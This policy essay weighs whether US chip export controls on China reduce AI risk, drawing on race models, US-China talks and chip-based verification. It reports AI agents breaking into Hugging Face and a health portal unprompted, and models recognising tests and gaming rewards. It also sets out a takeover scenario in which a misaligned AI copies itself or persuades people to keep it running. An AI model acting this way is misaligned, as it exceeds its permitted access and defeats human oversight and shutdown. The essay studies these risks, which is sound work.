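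He made that argument in an interview with ChinaTalk about a week later. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. He conceded that the plan might be futile. A year later he wrote that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that it made no sense to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the critical period, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

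By September 2026, Amodei wanted American companies to slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study deception and cheating in real models. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little because models were too weak. But he insisted that the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake, and he wanted to keep the limits on chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

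The actual lead is much shorter than the two years in his example. Chinese models trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's index, and a quarter of that is less than two months. On the Institute for Progress's estimates, each halving of China's compute adds about three months to the lead. Stretching it to two years would therefore take five or six halvings, leaving China with 2 or 3% of its current compute, which is a far larger cut than the present controls make.

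A pause might shrink the American lead more slowly than these figures imply. Chinese laboratories learn a good deal from American models' answers, so they would also slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models. Six months of extra safety work might then shrink the lead by less than six months.

### How racing could lead to a loss of control

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing could end with people losing control of AI altogether. One reason they give is that the rewards used in training only approximate what developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about a model's aims, because many different aims would produce it. Tests may not reveal those aims either, since leading models can often recognise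 a test and sometimes behave differently because of it.

Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and a system that is switched off cannot achieve any. A superintelligent system with a mistaken aim would therefore have reason to gain power and avoid being shut down, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading people to leave it running. It could harm people without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues borrow an example from Stephen Hawking, who compared the danger to a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill.

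They do not claim that this will happen. They cite a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that such systems pose a large risk to humanity's survival or that they pose none. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

A race increases the danger because developers can build AI faster if they disregard safety. They have less time for safety research and spend less on it, and secrecy makes public debate harder. Even responsible developers may cut corners if they expect the winner to dominate, and the least cautious of them could decide the outcome for everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argued against racing in an earlier paper. Triolo's complaint that American policy has blocked progress on safety rules supports the same conclusion.

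However, this is an argument against racing, and a government could restrict chip sales to China while regulating its own developers strictly. Rendall and colleagues say little about the controls, but they mention Washington's repeated loosening of them as a sign that it has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. This implies that strict controls would be a sign of racing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to presenting the situation in aggressively adversarial terms.

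Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of its lead to do extra work on alignment, which means giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for it. He also seemed to assume that China would not attack first.

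### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

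Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will not try to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

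*s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

| Case | Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| Clear lead | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Close race, less enmity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Moderate lead and enmity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Lead and enmity both doubled | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

With a clear lead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.75. The follower would have to set its own safety level below 0.15 to overtake, and it can get a value of 0.15 (0.75 × 0.2) by letting the leader win. In the close race, a leader that chose 0.75 would lose to a less careful rival, so it lowers its safety level to 0.125.

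The controls increase the leader's lead, Δ, as Amodei hopes. If they also convince each country that the other is an enemy, they increase enmity, *e*, as critics fear. Under this formula, the leader becomes safer only if Δ grows by a larger proportion than *e*. In the last two rows, both double and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China.

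Enmity could be high, and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people during the Cold War said they would be "better dead than Red". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when self-interest would lead countries to pause instead. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and treats the advantage of winning as a separate quantity, so a country can regard an uncontrolled superintelligence as worse than a rival's victory and therefore have a reason to stop.

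Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are each drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
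| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak may gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close may take fewer precautions. But governments cannot avoid knowing what their own laboratories can do, so only the last two rows are relevant. At moderate enmity, knowing a rival's capability makes the race safer. At the highest enmity it makes no difference here, but if capabilities range up to 1.5, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 52%. Critics expect separate AI industries to leave each side knowing less about the other. In a very hostile race, that might slightly reduce the risk of an accident while raising the risk of miscalculation.

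Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later narrowed this warning. They found that making capabilities public reduces risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory, as summarised in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

### When the nearest rival is American

In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety depends on the gap between it and the second-ranked team, whichever country that team is in. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in two months at most, while Chinese laboratories were still well behind. If the two leading teams are both American, holding China back does not change that gap and gives the leader no more room to be careful.

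The controls matter more if American companies act together. A binding American limit on the pace of development would make the companies behave more like a single team, so the second-ranked team would be Chinese. Amodei's plan combines coordination among companies in democratic countries with continued limits on chips for China. Judging by the model, the chip limits do little for safety without that coordination.

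Companies find it hard to sustain coordination on their own. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which every advance at the frontier adds to a shared risk of disaster. In the model, companies facing high risk would stop if, and only if, their rivals stopped. When they cannot easily observe each other, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each company waits for another to give up first. Independent evaluators inside the companies would help. The same reasoning applies between countries, where monitoring is harder.

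Theft can also remove a lead before anyone uses it for safety. Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and Hatz reports that Toby Ord therefore expects key ideas about AI to leak even under wartime secrecy, leaving little time for safety work at the end. For this reason, Ord rejects plans that postpone the work until just before a developer builds powerful AI. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous and safety spending can backfire by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

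*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* comes closest to modelling chip controls, because the AI developers in its model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A big enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, since that developer can win easily and use the rest of its compute for safety. But a small subsidy that helps the weaker developer catch up can make a disaster more likely if systems become much harder to make safe as they improve, because it encourages both developers to neglect safety. Subsidising the developer that takes safety more seriously reliably reduces the risk only if it is much more careful than its rivals. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

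Chip controls resemble such a subsidy, because they make compute more expensive only for Chinese developers. By this reasoning, the controls make misaligned AI less likely only if they give American developers a large advantage and those developers are much more careful than Chinese ones.

### Whether American developers use their lead for safety

Anthropic waited two months before offering the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which is the clearest case of a company using its lead for protection. That time went into protecting other people's software rather than into research on the model's alignment. In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, so anyone counting on it to stop when necessary had to trust its judgement.

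Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all backed his September proposal, and that Altman agreed to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins."

On 29 September Trump and the companies signed a White House accord instead. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four voluntary layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor, and makes a committee of independent directors responsible for fixing problems. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president. The accord leaves open the possibility of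 making these steps law, but none of them limits the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

Competition among the companies also works against restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He describes a handful of companies racing for customers and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace.

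In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a company ahead of the field speeds up the whole field. He argues that a leader can still improve its rivals' behaviour, because other companies copy practices that attract staff, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His new proposals include legal speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. He also thinks its best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, so persuading others to copy them does little to make up for speeding up the race.

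Politicians and companies have also cited the race with China as a reason to avoid safety rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by the states. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for a lead that vanishes in months. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

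That argument also weakens the case for using the controls to gain time, since a short lead leaves little time for safety work. Supporters can reply that the controls are meant to make the lead last longer, and that Chinese models were still four to eight months behind in 2026 tests of cyber skills. But a longer lead would help only if developers used the extra time for safety work, and the American government has so far refused to make them slow down.

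The controls may even cause dangerous American systems to arrive slightly sooner. Because the world's chip factories are full, many of the chips that China cannot buy go to American companies. If sales were unrestricted, China might buy the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s a year. If American companies got all of these instead, bringing their share of Nvidia's output to 72%, their yearly supply would be about a quarter larger than under unrestricted sales. Again assuming that each doubling of compute is worth about three months of progress, this would speed up American progress by about a month. This matters for misalignment because the most capable systems are the most likely to escape control, and American companies build them first.

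### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Chinese developers have made more safety promises than their reputation suggests. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for risks and be more open about safety. In July 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced models, including loss of control.

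Tests suggest that practice has lagged behind these promises. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. However, these results measure how easily a model can be misused, which is different from whether it is misaligned. A model that complies with malicious requests could be doing exactly what its users want, and refusing such requests would not rule out a mistaken aim.

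The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, covers a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba were graded in the D range, as were Meta and xAI, two American companies with enormous supplies of chips. A shortage of compute therefore cannot fully explain poor safety practice. OpenAI was among the best-graded companies, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face seven months later.

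*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* sets the condition that the favoured developer should be much more careful than its rivals. In the grades, the best American companies were clearly ahead of the Chinese ones, but the American companies as a group were not, and the controls favour all the American companies.

In theory, scarcity could make a laboratory's models either safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives a formula for what happens when a developer has less compute but divides it between performance and safety in the same proportions. Let α and β measure how quickly compute improves safety and performance, and let θ measure how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it improves. If compute changes by a factor *k*, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

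*k*^(α − θβ).

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a laboratory with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster loses half its compute. If θ is 2, the chance rises to 85%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 77%, because the loss of safety research matters more. Nobody knows the real values. The calculation assumes that the laboratory keeps spending the same share on safety, but critics of the controls expect a laboratory that is falling behind to cut that share.

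Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) provide the best experimental support for the critics' view in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played a development race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

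Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and those who were ahead were less likely to. The most reliable pattern in the data was that players tended to choose it after their opponent had. If laboratories behave the same way, the controls would make American developers more careful and Chinese developers less careful, and each side's carelessness would encourage the other's.

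This is weak evidence about laboratories. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after the predictions they had registered in advance failed. They had expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The players risked only their own payoffs, whereas a misaligned AI system could harm people who had no part in the race.

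No public evidence links a Chinese laboratory's supply of compute to the effort it puts into safety. The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 suggests that scarcity slows new models, but the sources who described it did not say whether the company was using the time for tests or had cut tests to catch up. Basic safeguards need fairly little compute, since checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests takes far less than training it. Scarcity is more likely to hold back research that needs many large experiments, such as training several versions of a model to see when deception appears.

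A Chinese laboratory slowed by the controls can still benefit from safety research done elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligent system, so each has reason to share a solution. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If American researchers find reliable safety methods first and publish them, slower Chinese progress gives Chinese developers more time to adopt those methods before they need them. This may be the best safety argument for delaying China, and it does not require American companies to slow down. But it depends on American researchers finding a solution in time, and on Chinese developers trusting and using it.

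### Whether scarcity makes dangerous AI cheaper

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because its engineers were finding ways to use scarce chips more efficiently. The spread of cheaper training methods is a more serious worry for misalignment. If scarcity leads to ways of training a dangerous model on a small budget, more developers can build one, including some who don't care about safety.

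Amodei disputed the premise that month. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling by a factor of about four each year, and that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with this trend. According to reports he cited, DeepSeek had some 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories had. He concluded that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. His company competes with DeepSeek, but a laboratory with that many chips was not a good example of extreme scarcity, which also limits what anyone can infer from R1.

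If the cost of training a given model falls fourfold each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million in about 3.3 years. If a shortage of compute raised the rate to fivefold, this would take about 2.9 years, so smaller developers could afford the model five or six months earlier. Cutting China's compute to a quarter would delay its developers by about as long, but the faster fall in costs would help every developer in the world who learned the methods.

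A shortage of chips might not speed up the discovery of more efficient methods much, because it also limits the experiments engineers need to find them. American companies look for savings too, even with plenty of chips, because a more efficient method lets them train a better model for the same money. Amodei expected them to adopt DeepSeek's innovations and keep spending billions. Efficient methods published in China can therefore help the leading American companies advance faster, as well as helping smaller developers.

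Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If they are right, no limit on chips can permanently keep careless people from getting it, and the months that the controls gain will be useful only if someone finds a reliable way to align such systems before that happens.

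## Whether the controls obstruct or support agreements on AI risk

If chip controls can only delay dangerous AI, the two governments will eventually need rules that both follow. Critics such as Triolo doubt that Beijing will work seriously on safety with a government trying to hold it back. Supporters reply that China has more reason to make concessions while Washington controls something Beijing wants. The two countries have discussed AI several times since 2024, with the controls in force throughout.

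### From Geneva to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, four weeks after Washington tightened its chip rules. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology controls. At the meeting, they raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round is known to have followed under Biden.

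The Geneva meeting on AI risk fits the critics' account well, because China used part of it to complain about the chip controls. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Washington issued its next large package of chip controls about two weeks later.

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to a formal dialogue on governing AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, and American officials kept the chip controls off the agenda.

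During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the texts they published, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text defines an incident, assigns staff to the channel or gives a date for it to open.

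In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says the channel still needs each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Triolo thinks one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have.

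According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still described the channel on 10 November as one the two sides had agreed to establish. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. There is no public sign that the channel was working by early December.

Trump wanted little more than this. He told reporters in September that the United States was leading by at least a year and would not slow down or open up its work to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He would presumably want to protect that lead even without chip controls.

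### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Washington published its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury, which helped write the rule, also leads the AI dialogue for the United States, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, Global Times reported.

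Xi nevertheless went ahead with the meeting. He welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking office, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Military contacts continued. Officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss how to avoid dangerous encounters between their forces (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)).

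No chip rule is known to have led Beijing to break off talks with Washington, though other disputes have. Beijing cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to the island.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in every major military operation that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's account of the meeting includes a general call to keep AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article raises the question of whether a commander could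 approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

| Subject | Where the agreement appears | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear weapons use (2024) | Both governments' statements | No published way to check it |
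| AI dialogue | Both governments' statements | First session held in September, next one due on 27 November |
| AI incident channel | Both governments' statements | No public sign that it operates |
| Memorandum on preventing military crises | China's September statement | Unfinished |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent's account on television | No published text or definitions |

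Even a written version of the last promise would not prevent the kind of misjudgement that decision-support systems make most likely, because an officer who approves whatever such a system suggests is still "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

### What the record can settle

The controls have not made talks impossible. Biden and Xi arranged talks four weeks after one set of restrictions, and Trump and Xi met three days after another. But the resulting agreements are limited, and nobody can know whether they would have gone further without the controls.

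There are some signs that disputes over chips hinder agreement on AI risk. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks. She thinks Beijing sees American officials fighting among themselves and does not know whom to talk to. On 1 December China's commerce ministry listed the remote-access rule among American measures that it said departed from the two leaders' consensus, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* (2026).

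There is also little evidence for the supporters' view that the controls give Washington leverage. No published agreement gives China chips in return for a promise about AI safety, so there is no example of that leverage working. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators took the American request for AI talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race.

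The talks may have affected the controls more than the reverse. According to American media reports cited by CNA, Trump put off tougher chip limits around the time of his trip to China. He told reporters he did not want to "insult China just before you get there."

Both leaders also had reasons to meet that were unrelated to AI. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, they had not finished negotiating tariff cuts, and Washington wanted more rare earths. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei thought Trump badly needed a success after his party's losses in the midterm elections. These interests could have kept the talks going despite the controls.

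Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. On that reasoning, the controls would help negotiations only if they held China back so far that it gave up hope of catching up. Halving China's compute would set it back about three months, which would hardly be enough, and a much larger cut would add to Beijing's fear of permanent decline.

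### Trading chips for commitments

Washington could offer chips openly as part of a bargain. The usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Member countries would regulate their frontier AI developers, share the benefits of AI, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules, partly through export controls.

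A version for China might offer Nvidia's better chips in return for safety tests before each major release, prompt reports of incidents, and inspections to confirm that the chips do not reach the military. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales did not require safety tests or incident reports.

The comparison with the nuclear treaty has limits. China is one of the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, and it would be unlikely to accept an inferior position in AI and would probably ask for inspections of American laboratories too. If a buyer cheats, a supplier can stop delivering the fresh fuel a reactor needs, but a chip already delivered keeps working for years. The nuclear treaty also did not stop North Korea, which joined in 1985, from announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

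Rented chips would suit such a bargain better than sold ones, because a data centre operator can cut off a tenant within hours. The November rule requires licences for large rentals, and the United States could attach safety conditions to those licences. But the risk of being cut off would make rentals unattractive to China, which has already seen the United States stop sales of the H20 without warning.

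The offer will probably lose value over time. Unrestricted sales might now add the equivalent of 3.4 million H100s a year to China's supply, nearly four times Huawei's expected output in 2026. If Huawei reaches the 12 to 18 million in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, the same addition would equal a fifth to just over a quarter of its output. Chinese companies may have more to spend by then, so the decline could be smaller.

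The United States can already win few concessions by offering older chips, because Beijing has blocked deliveries of the H200. Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be worth more to China, but Trump told Fox News that the United States could allow their sale in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA). If Chinese officials believe him, they have less reason to make concessions for the same chips now.

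Many supporters of the controls object to any such bargain on principle. They argue that if the chips are too dangerous for the PLA to have, a promise to test models does not make the chips safe to sell. Bargaining also encourages China to create new grievances that it can trade away, as it did in 2025, when halting rare earth exports helped it regain access to the H20. And the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make chipmaking machines, may be less willing to give up sales for a security policy that Washington treats as negotiable.

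These are real drawbacks, but Beijing has no reason to change its behaviour if nothing it does could lead Washington to relax the controls. Washington has already bargained over chips, for rare earths and a planned 15% of the revenue. Trading chip access for safety commitments would at least be aimed at AI risk. The main weakness is that somebody would have to check whether China kept its word.

### What a chip could prove

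Several researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to check promises about AI. The simplest method establishes where a chip is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

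300 × *t* / 2 kilometres away.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip in a Malaysian data centre replies within 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 kilometres of the server, so it cannot be in China, whose southern coast is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply would not prove smuggling, because networks also add delays.

This method would help enforce the existing controls but would contribute little to an agreement on safety. It does not reveal who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could rent the chip in Malaysia without moving it.

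Checking what a chip has done is harder. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes one method. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips and ask the developer for a training record that accounts for them. They would then repeat small parts of the training to check that the record was genuine.

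Inspectors would not need to visit many chips. If a forbidden training run used a share *f* of a country's chips, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips would include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A run on 28,000 H100s would have used about 1% of the compute that ChinaTalk counted for China in April 2026. If all of China's chips were H100s, checking a sample of 300 would give a 95% chance of detecting the run. Two rivals could use such a scheme to verify compliance with a limit on the size of training runs, or with a promise to test every model above a certain size, without publishing their models.

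The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from every chip in the country and that nobody has tampered with the stored fingerprints. A laboratory that trained its model entirely on hidden chips would never appear in the sample. Limits on training also wouldn't prevent every danger, since a state could use many copies of an existing model for cyberattacks. Inspectors would need other records to find out what a chip had done during inference.

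A separate Chinese AI industry would cause the most trouble for an agreement here. By ChinaTalk's April count, Chinese companies had made about a third of China's computing power, and smugglers had brought in a sixth. A scheme built into American chips would not cover Chinese-made chips, and owners of smuggled chips would have good reason not to register them. Chips already in use also lack much of the hardware the scheme would need. As Chinese production grows, the scheme would cover a smaller share of China's computing power.

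Lifting the controls might not solve this, because Beijing has turned down American chips it could have had. Chinese chipmaking is concentrated in Huawei and a few other companies, so if Beijing wanted an agreement, it could instead order them to put verification hardware in most new Chinese chips.

### The fear of remote control

Beijing has reason to worry about any American device that reports on Chinese computers. If a chip can be used to verify what it has computed, its designer may also have built in a way to block certain work or shut the chip down on command. China's internet regulator has already raised this concern about the H20 chip, and the bill in Congress to require location checks on exported chips is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

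Pakistan's distrust of American help with nuclear security is a discouraging precedent for agreements on AI risk. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American equipment might contain a hidden switch that could disable their warheads. China has much more reason for suspicion than Pakistan, which was then receiving large amounts of American aid.

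The two governments could instead build a device together. In the late 1990s American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. An inspector would see only a red or green light. The experts built working prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

A device for AI could work on the same principle. Engineers from both countries would agree on an open design and make a batch. Each side would choose some units at random to take apart, and the rest would go into data centres in both countries. A sealed device connected to a cluster might confirm that no training run had exceeded the agreed limit without revealing the model or its data. It could monitor Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, and if it only received information, it could not switch them off.

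Nobody has shown that such a box would work against a state determined to cheat. But it would address the Chinese objection, because neither government would have to trust hardware that the other had designed alone.

### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Governments can also help each other avoid accidents without any verification. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines how the United States shared, or declined to share, nuclear safety and security technology with its rivals.

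The best-known example is the permissive action link, the code lock for nuclear weapons that Rendall and colleagues cited. American officials described the idea to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, partly through a public speech that a Pentagon lawyer gave about two months after the Cuban missile crisis. At the time, the United States and its allies were enforcing a broad embargo on advanced technology exports to the Soviet bloc. An embargo on selling hardware to a rival therefore need not prevent countries from sharing safety ideas.

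Later cases went less smoothly. China sought American help with such locks in the 1990s, but the United States declined. Ding attributes the difficulty mainly to the technology itself. A speech could convey the general idea of a lock, but modern safety devices are built deep into a weapon. Teaching another country to make them requires long contact between engineers who trust each other, and it can reveal how the teaching country's own weapons work.

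The same distinction probably applies to AI. A laboratory can publish a test for deception, and a Chinese laboratory can copy it the next day. A method that depends on details of how the laboratory trains its best model would be much harder to share without also helping the recipient build more capable models.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint research on AI safety would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. They concluded that research on verification and on shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling an incident, may be suitable. Such work concerns how to check or manage AI systems, and rivals can do much of it without showing each other how to build better ones.

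Bessent's plans for the dialogue include exchanging best practices for testing models before their release. How safe that is depends on how much detail the governments share. They can agree that every powerful model should be tested for knowledge of biological weapons. But if they exchanged the full questions and answers, they might also exchange some of the knowledge they wanted to contain.

The chip controls do not stop American and Chinese researchers from discussing published safety methods, nor do they restrict a channel for communicating about incidents. They could, however, hinder joint work on a verification device. American rules cover both chips and the technology for designing advanced ones, so an Nvidia engineer might need a licence to work through the device's design with counterparts at Huawei. Washington could grant that licence without allowing more chip sales to China.
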